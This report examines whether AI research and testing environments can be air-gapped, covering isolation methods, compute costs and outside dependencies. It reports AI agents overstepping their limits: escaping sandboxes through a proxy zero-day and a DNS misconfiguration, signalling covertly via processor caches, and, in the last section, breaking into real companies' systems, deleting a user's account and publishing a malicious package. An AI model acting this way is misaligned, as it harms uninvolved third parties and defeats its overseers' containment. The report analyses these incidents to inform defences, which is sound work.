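# Air-gapping large AI research environments: compute, outside dependencies and the limits of containment software

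## What an air gap is and how AI research environments are connected

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing without direct internet access reached the internet through the internal server that supplied their software. This setup is common in AI research. Most machines have no direct internet connection but can connect to a few programs that do, so the isolation is only as secure as those programs.

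An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can act over many steps. The server was a package cache, which fetches ready-made software from public registries, stores it and hands out copies. It needed an internet connection to do this, and the agents used that connection by exploiting what OpenAI (2026) described as a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the maker. If OpenAI had air-gapped the whole environment, including the server, the agents would have had no internet connection to use.

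### The definition

The usual official definition of an air gap comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a US government body that sets security rules for systems that handle the country's most sensitive information. CNSS (2015) defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, and where any logical connection "is not automated", so data crosses only by hand, under human control. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a shorter glossary from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, repeats this almost word for word.

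Under this definition, an air gap is a relation between two systems, so calling a computer air-gapped means little without saying what it is air-gapped from. The definition also permits data to cross, since a person may carry a disk between the two systems as often as they like.

The word "physically" leaves some doubt about whether an air-gapped system can have a radio connection. In 2022, members of a standards group for web security certificates discussed adding "or wirelessly" to the official text. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied that "air gapped" should mean a separation that nobody can overcome without physical manipulation. On that stricter reading, an air-gapped system has no wired or wireless connection to outside networks, so data crosses only by a separate, deliberate act.

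### Four weaker arrangements

Many systems that people describe as isolated do not have a full air gap. Grades of isolation differ in what has to fail before something gets out.

A one-way link comes closest to an air gap. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *data diode* as a network device that lets data travel in only one direction. Most network software requires replies, so commercial products add programs that simulate them. In NIST's entry for *unidirectional gateway*, the hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the source network, while the software copies databases and imitates servers. When a laboratory points such a link inward to receive updates, data can leave by that route only if the hardware is faulty or installed backwards. A software bug may corrupt what arrives, but it cannot create a return path. The same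 device can also be pointed outward, as when a power plant uses one to publish its sensor readings, and it then sends data out continuously.

With an allow-list, the physical connection exists in both directions. The list names the destinations a system may contact, and a firewall or similar device blocks everything else. (CISA uses the older word "whitelist", and applies it to permitted programs as well as permitted hosts.) Data can get out if an administrator writes too broad a rule, the firewall has a flaw, or a permitted destination can pass data on to a forbidden one. The last route, called transitive access, requires no malfunction. For example, a code-hosting site on the list may let any user publish a file publicly.

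Some networks reach the outside only through a proxy, a program that makes network requests on behalf of others. A machine behind the proxy has no route to the internet, and its direct attempts to connect fail, so from the inside the network looks much like an air-gapped one. But the proxy does have a route, and it has to process input from the machines it is meant to restrict, so a single flaw in it can be enough to give them access to the internet. OpenAI's package cache was a proxy in this sense.

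The loosest of these arrangements is a sandbox on a machine with internet access. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. A flaw in the sandbox software or a single wrong setting can give the code whatever access the host machine has, including access to the internet.

Engineers usually combine these measures, such as by running a sandbox on a host whose allow-list contains only a proxy. The combination helps when an attacker must defeat each layer in turn, but much less when the other layers all allow traffic through one component, because the attacker can then target that component alone.

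### Stuxnet and other crossings

A network flaw alone is not enough to breach a true air gap, but attackers have crossed air gaps many times. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. The security company Symantec found that an early version contained code to close valves at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant.

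Engineers often program such controllers from Windows computers that have no connection to the internet or even to the internal network. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, published in 2011, describes how the worm could have reached these computers, but labels the scenario as speculation based on the worm's technical features. In this scenario, a contractor or an insider, knowingly or not, brings the infection into the organisation, perhaps on a removable drive. The worm spreads across the local network, and removable drives then carry it to the isolated programming computers.

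The gap did make the attack harder. The key computers were unlikely to have outbound internet access, so the attackers could not rely on controlling the worm remotely and had to build everything the sabotage required into it. The worm used four unpatched Microsoft flaws. The attackers also had to let it copy itself widely in the hope of reaching the right machine. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, far beyond the five organisations the attackers had targeted.

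The air gap was intact by the CNSS definition, since the data was carried across by a person, who may not have known what was on the drive. An air gap therefore protects a system only as well as people check what they carry over it, and attacks since Stuxnet support this. ESET (2021), another security company, compared all 17 malware frameworks then known to target air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives to move data across. About half could carry stolen information out but gave the attacker no way to send new commands in. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a more recent campaign, found in December 2025, in which a North Korean state-backed group used removable media to reach disconnected systems.

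Laboratory researchers have also sent data across air gaps by radio and sound. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) showed that malware can turn a computer's memory into a crude radio transmitter. Moving data to and from memory produces a faint radio signal, so the malware writes to memory to send a 1 and pauses to send a 0. A nearby radio receiver picks up the pattern. In tests on three PCs, the slowest setting worked without errors at 7 metres. The fastest reached 1,000 bits per second, but only out to 3 metres and with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong. Leaking a 4,096-bit encryption key takes between about four seconds at the fastest setting and forty at the slowest. *Mind The Gap* (2024) surveys similar work with sound, including signals sent by cooling fans, by inkjet printers, and between the loudspeakers of two computers that have no microphone.

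A channel like this breaks the air gap even under the official definition, because it is an automated connection, even without a cable. The threat remains mostly hypothetical in practice. ESET found no case of actual or suspected use among the 17 frameworks and advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. Guri's attack also requires malware inside the machine and a receiver nearby. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code meets the first requirement from the start, so the absence of a receiver matters more than it does in an ordinary office.

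### Air-gapped clouds and human readers

An entire cloud can be air-gapped. Its machines communicate with one another over ordinary networks, and the air gap separates them all from outside networks. In 2014 Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced AWS Top Secret-East, which it describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. AWS has since offered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of its time, in its Top Secret cloud. *Google Distributed Cloud* also comes in a version that needs no connection to Google or the public internet.

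These products show that a large language model can run without the internet. They provide little evidence about whether a company could develop one that way, because serving a finished model to customers is much steadier and more predictable than training and testing new ones. An air gap also does not restrict an agent's movement inside the network, so an agent that broke out of its sandbox in a classified cloud would still have a large network to move around in.

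The definition is most awkward when a person acts on a system's output. Suppose a researcher asks an isolated model for a script, copies it to a laptop and runs it without reading it. The air gap is formally intact because a human moved the data deliberately, but the model's code is now running on a connected machine.

The CNSS glossary's entry for *logical perimeter*, which NIST reproduces, handles this better. It defines a system's boundary as including everyone who receives the system's output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority", and adds that the place where this review happens is commonly called an air gap. By this definition, the researcher's laptop is inside the perimeter. Reliable review is the more useful test for data that a hostile or careless program may have written. It is also far more demanding, because a person could not read a million lines of code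 in a month, even though carrying them across a room takes a minute.

### The parts of a research environment

A research environment is the set of computers, networks and services on which a company trains and tests models before release. Its layout is easiest to understand by following a single task, such as an agent's attempt to repair a faulty program.

The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, sit in the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Software on the machines that hold these chips feeds text to the model and collects the text that comes back. The model does nothing else by itself. A separate program, the agent loop, sends the model a description of the task. The model's reply contains a command, for example to run a faulty program's tests. The loop extracts the command and passes it to a sandbox on another machine,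 where it runs. The loop then adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. It repeats these steps until the model's reply marks the task as finished or the loop reaches a limit.

*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes this separation in Inspect, the institute's testing framework. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it at the model's request, so the code the agent writes never shares a sandbox with the program that controls the test.

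Talk of a model "escaping" its sandbox can be misleading, because in this layout the model runs outside the sandbox. When an agent breaks out, its commands reach further than anyone intended, but the weights stay on the company's accelerators and the loop keeps calling them. Stopping the loop stops the agent, unless the agent has already left a program running somewhere else.

According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, the cybersecurity experiments that OpenAI began on July 8, 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be fully isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a sandbox service gave each run its own container (a light kind of sandbox), with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer as the task required. Engineers set the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules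 differed between workloads. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access, while others could fetch packages from internal servers or view web pages through a cache that applied central rules.

Many runs share services outside their containers: the package servers and web cache, and storage for datasets, logs and saved copies of the weights. Sharing saves much copying and upkeep, but two containers with no network route to each other may both be able to read and write on the same server. If so, they can pass data through it and are not isolated from each other.

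### Containers and virtual machines

The two common ways to build a sandbox differ in what they share with the host machine. Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A container is a group of programs with its own set of files and its own view of the network, both provided by the host's kernel. All the containers on a machine use that one kernel, so a flaw in it can allow code to escape from any of them.

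A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and runs its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. Code that takes over the virtual machine's kernel controls only the imitated computer, and must exploit another flaw, usually in the hypervisor, to reach the real one. Virtual machines generally start more slowly and use more memory than containers, which adds up across thousands of runs. A container can also run inside a virtual machine, and some of OpenAI's test sandboxes ran inside virtual machines.

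AISI's toolkit reflects the trade-off. It offers Docker Compose for simple sets of containers, Kubernetes for larger environments where containers must start and stop automatically with demand, and virtual machines managed with Proxmox for high-risk tests.

Neither kind of sandbox determines what the code inside may contact. AISI's guidance therefore grades isolation separately for tools (what the model can use), the host (whether code can break out to the machine underneath) and the network. A test setup can isolate well on one of these and badly on another. For example, agents in a flawless virtual machine with a route to a faulty proxy can get out through the proxy without breaking the virtual machine.

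### Training and testing without the usual safeguards

Much of the work in these sandboxes is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent's attempt consists of real commands run in a sandbox, so the containers must be running and in use throughout training. Training also reinforces unwanted tricks if they raise the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in one training run that fed into the model behind most of the July activity, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed network settings, and that training then reinforced this behaviour.

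The rest is largely capability evaluation, which measures the most a model can do. OpenAI's July experiments used one called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer, known as a flag. A company wants such results before release so it can decide which safeguards the public version needs.

Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or actions and block them. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the classifiers it uses in its products because it wanted to estimate the model's maximum ability. With them on, a low score could mean either that the model is bad at hacking or that a classifier blocked its attempts. A company that confused the two would underrate what a user could do after getting around the classifier. This reasoning is sound, but it means that the company removes some of the protections from a model it does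 not yet understand and instructs it to break software, so safety depends heavily on the sandbox.

### Three aims of isolation

Isolation can keep intruders out, stop model weights from leaving, or confine an agent's actions to the environment. Discussions of AI security often conflate these goals, but a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

Air gaps are traditionally used to keep intruders out, usually to protect data. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped AI on these grounds. A cloud provider can see its customers' queries, but an organisation that runs a model on its own disconnected network keeps them private. The classified clouds exist for much the same reason, and in both cases the concern is outsiders rather than the model itself.

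The weights need to stay inside because anyone who has the file can run the model, with or without the developer's safeguards. The thief could be a foreign intelligence service, an employee, or in principle an AI agent. Large files are harder to steal because they take longer to send. At 1,000 bits per second, the speed of Guri's fastest radio signal, a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years to send out. Even on a fast connection, a limit on outgoing traffic can slow the theft enough for someone to notice. Encryption and access rules also help. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

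Limiting how much data can leave doesn't contain an agent's actions, because a request that logs in to a stranger's server with a leaked password fits in a few hundred bytes. A firewall that rejects incoming connections doesn't contain them either, because the agent starts inside the network with permission to run code, and the traffic that matters is outgoing (egress). The inward one-way link is excellent at holding in both weights and actions, but it would let in an intruder's malware along with software updates.

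In July 2026, agents acted outside their containment. OpenAI's response treats the aims separately, with more isolated sandboxes and tighter internet access for agents, and stricter control of the weights. A well-run air gap around the whole research environment would serve all three aims. The objections to building one are practical, starting with the number of computers it would have to enclose.

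## Compute: why large experiments run on shared, networked clusters

The usual case against air-gapping AI research is that the experiments need too much hardware, shared by too many people, for anyone to disconnect it. The argument has four premises:

1. The experiments need very large clusters, meaning thousands of accelerators wired together to work on the same job.
2. Many teams share these clusters, and a cloud company often runs them.
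3. The clusters depend on networked services, such as scheduling, logins, storage, security patches and telemetry (the measurements engineers use to watch the machines), and on staff who work remotely.
4. A second, disconnected cluster would cost too much or arrive too late.

These arguments are all partly true, but they apply much more to training a new model than to testing whether a model can break into computers, which is what OpenAI was doing in July 2026.

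### How much hardware experiments use

Operators run huge fleets of GPUs, the most common accelerators. According to a talk on GPU security at SoCal Linux Expo (2026), one operator was aiming for a million GPUs by the end of the year, and another had 250,000 in 32 data centres.

Much of this hardware is used for experiments rather than finished products. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. The final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that $5 billion. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that an air gap around all experiments would enclose most of the compute that a laboratory like OpenAI uses for research.

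That total doesn't measure the size of any single experiment. *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) quotes the software developer Martin Alderson, who guessed that OpenAI had been running a huge number of benchmarks at once, perhaps on several versions of the same model. Alderson was an outsider, but his guess fits Redwood Research's later count of tens of thousands of agents.

Testing on that scale mostly means running many small jobs. Each agent needs a model to call and a sandbox to work in but doesn't depend on the other agents, so a company with a small cluster can run the same test in batches and wait longer for the result. Training is much harder to divide because the accelerators each handle part of one calculation and must constantly exchange results.

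### Sharing, services and staff

Companies share clusters mainly because idle chips are expensive. The SoCal Linux Expo talk put the price of a GPU at $5 to $12 an hour, so a cluster of 2,048 GPUs wastes roughly $250,000 to $590,000 each day it sits idle. Sharing avoids much of this waste because scheduling software can assign free machines to the next team in the queue. A disconnected cluster can run only disconnected work, so it may sit idle between tests.

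Sharing also means that many people keep changing the system. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote in September 2026 that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the company's training environments, which need many different tools and resources. Nearly every post by the engineer drew five to ten replies telling the company to secure its sandboxes or unplug its models. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the engineer thought these replies showed how little the public understood the work, but still considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

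Many supporting services run outside the cluster. OpenAI's research machines used Microsoft's cloud identity service for logins in 2024, according to MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024). A post on the software blog tianpan.co (2026) lists other tools that stop working when an engineer cuts outbound access, including monitoring dashboards, password stores and the hosted models that grade other models' answers. Teams often discover these dependencies only when they try to disconnect.

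Even after the July incident, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI then set AI agents to attack the environment, and they found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services. The company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

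The dependence on outside services is real but avoidable. Classified clouds run their own logins, storage and schedulers inside the air gap. A one-way link could carry logs out, but authentication needs a reply, so it would have to move to a local server. These changes take a lot of engineering, and someone has to maintain a second version of everything, but they don't require more accelerators.

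Air-gapping would also be hard on staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that it would essentially mean moving research teams into the data centres, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He also doubted that the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

The Iowa point is weaker than it sounds, because an air-gapped network can cover more than one building. A company could put secure offices in the cities where its researchers live and connect them to the data centre by private encrypted lines, with no route to the internet. Its researchers still couldn't work on the cluster from home, and they would need a second computer to look anything up on the web. Adler's other point still holds, because a company that accepts these restrictions may fall behind rivals that don't.

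### What separation costs

A company that has to buy a second cluster faces a large bill. The SoCal Linux Expo talk priced 2,048 GPUs at more than $70 million, or about $34,000 each. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes fast-rising compute costs already straining the budgets of researchers who evaluate leading models, who are among the people who would run the tests.

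A company that already owns or rents a large fleet can disconnect part of it. The main burdens are engineering time and delayed research, and OpenAI's experience since July gives some idea of their size. The company first paused any work in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". These included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run was still on hold, and many workloads for the upcoming Astra model were waiting to move to more secure environments.

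OpenAI paused training a second time on September 20, when a model got out through a misconfigured DNS server (DNS translates website names into network addresses). It resumed training on October 1. On October 23 it announced, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it now trains its most advanced models offline. The models practise on a stored copy of the web, which OpenAI calls an "offline world" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

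OpenAI removed live internet access from its most demanding experiments in about three months, without first building a duplicate cluster. This wasn't an air gap, because the connections for supporting services remained. But it shows that OpenAI's large training runs don't need the live internet, which is evidence against the claim that large training runs in general do.

The alternatives to an air gap also use compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models, and its search for holes in the new environment used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A company that rejects an air gap as too expensive should compare the air gap's cost with these costs rather than with the cost of doing nothing.

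The time needed may be the better objection to full isolation. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give US laboratories the option of "security level 5" within three years. That level is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers and requires much more than an air gap. But if full isolation takes anything like three years, several generations of models will arrive before it is ready.

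### Ziyad Edher's case against an air gap

Anthropic's infrastructure staff have also argued against air gaps. In *So you think you can airgap?*, presented at the BSidesSF security conference, Edher (2026) answered the title's question with "No."

According to a published summary of the talk, Anthropic wants to protect Claude's weights, which take up several terabytes, from sophisticated attackers. Its researchers work remotely, which makes a true air gap impractical, and it can't assume that the machines in its own research cluster are trustworthy. Edher's solution relies on the fact that legitimate traffic leaving the cluster amounts to only megabytes per second. If Anthropic caps outgoing traffic near that level, a thief needs a long time to get the weights out. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. Rinberg and four co-authors note in a paper on the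 method that Anthropic has adopted such upload limits.

Limiting a connection's bandwidth gives researchers most of what they want from it while making it nearly useless for stealing a very large file. The limit does little against agents, whose attacks need hardly any bandwidth. The case for it also assumes that researchers must work remotely, which may be only a convenience for a particular dangerous test.

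Anthropic has since become stricter about tests. Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that it temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access, and now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection. Many of the connected tests could evidently be postponed.

### The calls for air-gapped tests

After the July incident, several security specialists called for the air-gapping that Edher had ruled out. Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at a research unit of the security company Sophos, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such a test should be run "completely air-gapped away from the internet". Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging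 Face Hack*, that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for a weakness in each layer that lets them reach the next.

In TechCrunch's *The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk*, Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, compared testing a model without its guardrails to putting the world's most capable hacker inside the environment. It would be unwise to run such a test with a network route whose security depends on one piece of software having no unknown flaws.

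The risk also falls on people other than those who save the money. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl told Alspach that anyone developing models with advanced hacking skills has a responsibility to protect the wider public from their tests. On this view, a company can't justify going without an air gap just by showing that one would slow its research.

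An air gap also doesn't depend on anyone noticing an attack. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, but OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on July 19. Without a physical network connection, the agents could not have reached those systems.

Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told TechCrunch that companies building such models should do so on an air-gapped network. She thinks the obstacle is companies' unwillingness to spend what it takes, not ignorance, and said they "probably won't until they're forced to". If she is right, companies that call air-gapping infeasible often mean that it costs more than they want to pay.

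None of these specialists estimated the cost, and some of them work for firms that sell security services. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, objected that measuring a model's abilities requires conditions as close as possible to a real threat, which may include controlled internet access. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports his suggestion and notes that Irregular's own misconfigurations had let models onto the internet during some evaluations. A test that hides a model's real abilities is also dangerous, because the company may then release the model with too few safeguards.

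Lahav's point applies to some tests much more than others. An agent that has to research a target on the live web can't work behind an air gap. ExploitGym doesn't need web access, since OpenAI supplies the software to be attacked and meant to keep the agents offline anyway. If the isolation had been physical, with the necessary packages copied in beforehand, the test would still have measured what OpenAI designed it to measure. It might have measured it better, since agents could not have looked for the answers on other companies' servers.

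### A sizing example

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, illustrates how much hardware such a test would need. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte. A server with eight 192-gigabyte accelerators has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, so the whole model fits in one server with about 536 gigabytes to spare.

The spare memory limits how many agents the server can handle at once. While a model works on a task, the server stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written. Suppose this takes 100 kilobytes per token and each agent has 100,000 tokens in its context. Each agent then needs 10 gigabytes, and one server can handle about 50 agents. Running a thousand agents in parallel would take 20 servers, or 160 accelerators.

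The sandboxes add little hardware. At two processor cores each, a thousand sandboxes need 2,000 cores, which about eleven ordinary 192-core servers can provide. The whole experiment would fit in one small machine room. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, so they could all run there at the same time.

Suppose a full reinforcement-learning run consists of ten million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, or a trillion tokens in total, and the company wants it finished in 30 days. If each agent gets 30 tokens per second, a server produces 1,500 tokens per second, and generating the attempts takes about 260 servers, or a little over 2,000 accelerators. Adjusting the weights takes more. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per accelerator, that needs another 2,300 accelerators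 for the month, bringing the total to about 4,400.

The hardware costs in the table are based on $34,000 per accelerator, the rate implied by the SoCal Linux Expo talk. Chips with 192 gigabytes of memory probably cost more than the older chips used to derive that rate, and the table excludes the cost of buildings and power.

| Experiment | Accelerators | Approximate hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 agents at once | 8 | $270,000 |
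| 1,000 agents at once | 160 | $5.5 million |
| 10,000 agents at once | 1,600 | $55 million |
| Training run, 10 million attempts in a month | 4,400 | $150 million |
| Training run, 100 million attempts in a month | 44,000 | $1.5 billion |

These numbers are rough, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of several. Agents that keep a million tokens in context would need ten times the memory, which would raise the thousand-agent test to 1,600 accelerators. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, would need far less arithmetic in training. But the rows differ so much that errors of this size don't change the overall comparison.

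For a company with 250,000 accelerators, a thousand-agent test takes up less than 0.1 percent of the fleet and a ten-thousand-agent test 0.64 percent, so the need for compute is a very weak reason to run tests of this size on a shared, networked cluster. Hacking evaluations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour in a finished version of a model, and experiments on smaller models could all run on disconnected machines. The company would lose some flexibility, and its researchers would find the work more annoying.

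The largest training run in the table would take almost 18 percent of the same fleet. A company couldn't keep a spare cluster of that size for occasional use, so it would have to put its main cluster behind the air gap, along with all the services and people who depend on it. The argument that air-gapping is infeasible is strongest for runs this large. Tests that need the live web can't be moved behind an air gap at all, although there aren't many of them if OpenAI is right about "most evaluation".

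Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, may need the largest cluster. But the model runs no commands during pretraining, so there is no need to disconnect that cluster to contain an agent, though protecting the model's weights might be a reason to do so.

Laboratories could spread the cost of the smaller tests by sharing a facility. The technology company World Wide Technology already runs a centre where customers can test AI hacking tools without exposing live systems, as its vice president Chris Konrad told Alspach. However, using an outside facility would reduce one risk but add to another, because a laboratory would have to send it the weights of an unreleased model.

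### Finished models on classified networks

Governments already run advanced models on disconnected networks. Claude runs in AWS's Top Secret cloud, and Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft had spent 18 months on the project, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa.

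More such systems may follow. The US Defense Department has deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and four other technology companies, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), and it has cancelled its contract with Anthropic. A deal doesn't necessarily put a model on a classified network, so some of these companies may not supply such a system.

The Microsoft model was static. It could read the files users gave it but did not learn from them, which makes updating it fairly simple. When the developer has a better version, staff can carry the new weights across on a drive or send them through an inward one-way link. A trillion-parameter model is one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and the network may need a new version only every few months. Between updates, very little besides security patches has to cross the gap.

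Development is much harder to air-gap. The weights in a reinforcement-learning run change with every update, and the servers that generate the attempts need the new version each time. In the example above, that means sending a terabyte to each of about 260 servers, repeatedly, for a month. The gap would therefore have to enclose both these servers and the ones that adjust the weights. Researchers also keep changing the tasks, the grading programs and the sandbox software, and someone would have to carry each change made outside across the gap by hand.

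A capability evaluation is much more like the classified case than like training, because the weights stay fixed and the company can prepare the tasks in advance. Experience with classified networks therefore supports air-gapped testing fairly well, but offers little support for air-gapped training.

### Disconnecting only the sandboxes

A cheaper option is to leave the accelerators where they are and disconnect only the machines that run the agents' commands. An attack by an agent would come from these machines, which are ordinary computers. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the training cluster. The thousand-agent test needs about eleven, and the run of ten million attempts, with about 13,000 sandboxes open at once, needs about 135.

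The sandbox machines would have their own switches and storage, and a fixed copy of the software they need. They would have no route to the internet, the company's internal networks or any server that can reach either. An agent that broke out of its container and took over the machine running it could reach only other sandbox machines.

One channel has to remain to carry commands from the agent loop to the sandboxes and results back. If each of a thousand agents exchanges 10 kilobytes every ten seconds, the channel carries 100 exchanges per second, or about one megabyte per second. A very simple relay can handle that, but it is far too much for a person to transfer by hand. The connection is therefore automated, so the arrangement isn't an air gap under the CNSS definition.

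The results that sandboxed code returns are a risk because the code controls them and the loop has to read them. If the loop's software has a flaw, a specially crafted result could take control of the loop, which runs on a machine that can reach the accelerators and perhaps much else. The grading program faces the same risk when it opens the agent's finished work. OpenAI's August requirements address this risk by calling for stronger isolation both for code that a model writes and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output.

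Agents may also communicate with each other inside the disconnected group. During OpenAI's autumn tests, agents in separate virtual machines passed messages by changing data in a processor's cache, its small, fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. This could let them pool what they had learned about the relay, though it wouldn't get them onto the internet. Giving each run its own physical machine would close that route but require many more machines.

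The remaining channel is narrower than the July arrangement because it carries only commands and results. A package server has to process many file formats and fetch whatever its users request from outside, while a relay can limit the length of each message and accept only plain text. The relay is still software, and somebody has to write it correctly. It is harder to keep the rest of the work going once the sandboxes lose the package server, because experiments also need software, data and services that the company doesn't make itself.

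## Software, data and partners that experiments need from outside

An experiment behind an air gap can use only what someone has already carried in. Files are fairly easy to supply this way because they stay the same after copying. Live services are much harder to replace. Some experiments also depend on outside organisations to run part of the test or check its results.

### What a frozen copy costs

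An agent that repairs a program has to install the software packages the program uses, and those packages often need others. For a fixed set of tasks, engineers can run each task once on a connected machine, note which packages it installs, and copy those versions into the isolated environment. In open-ended work, an agent may choose a package that nobody predicted, so the company would have to copy most of a public registry, including any malicious packages in it. The copy also goes out of date. Keeping the old versions helps with a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), because results from March and September then depend on the same software, but the machines that run the experiment will lack recent security fixes unless staff keep bringing them in.

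Datasets and benchmark files are the easiest things to copy. They may be large, but they rarely change, and most of the effort goes into checking that they are complete and work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks outside testers to confirm that every hacking challenge has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task as intended often look for a way outside its limits.

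A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI now trains on, contains pages but can't respond as live sites do. An agent can't use it to open an account or read today's news. The copy is good enough for questions with settled answers, but using it to test whether a model can follow current events would be pointless, and a test that involves filling in forms would require working imitations of the sites.

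Many experiments also call a second model, for example to grade answers. If the company owns that model or can download its weights, it can run the model inside the air gap, though this takes up some accelerators. If the model belongs to a competitor that doesn't release the weights, the company would have to switch to another grader. That may change the scores, so the company would have to regrade its older results before comparing them with new ones.

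Test targets that another company runs are even harder to bring inside an air gap. AI developers hire specialist firms to build simulated corporate networks for their models to attack. A firm could hand over such a network as a set of virtual machines, but the developer could then train on it, which would spoil the test. The firm would also have to send someone whenever the network broke. Time is also short. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the testing company Irregular, describes running thousands of simulations on several models before a release, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

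The testing firm usually keeps the simulated network, while the developer keeps the model's weights. The firm's software calls the model through an API, an interface for sending text to a model and receiving its replies. Each command depends on the result of the one before, so the connection has to work throughout the test, which rules out an air gap between the two companies. The nearest substitute is an environment that can reach the model's API and nothing else. Anthropic made this the default for outside testers in August 2026, after looser arrangements had let its models into other organisations' systems.

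### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching its records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that staff found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, out of 141,006 in which it could have reached the internet. The systems belonged to three organisations. Anthropic could contact only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

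Irregular built the environments for all six runs. In each run, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The environment was in fact connected to the internet.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. After failing to get the flag from its intended target, it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional firm and found a real company with almost the same name. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the site and its users were real, but it treated them as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched.

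Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get the fictional company's machines to install it. It had spent most of the run trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One firm's scanner exposed login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

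An unreleased research model was partway through a task when the environment shut down its target machine, which had reached its 24-hour limit. The model searched for the machine online, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

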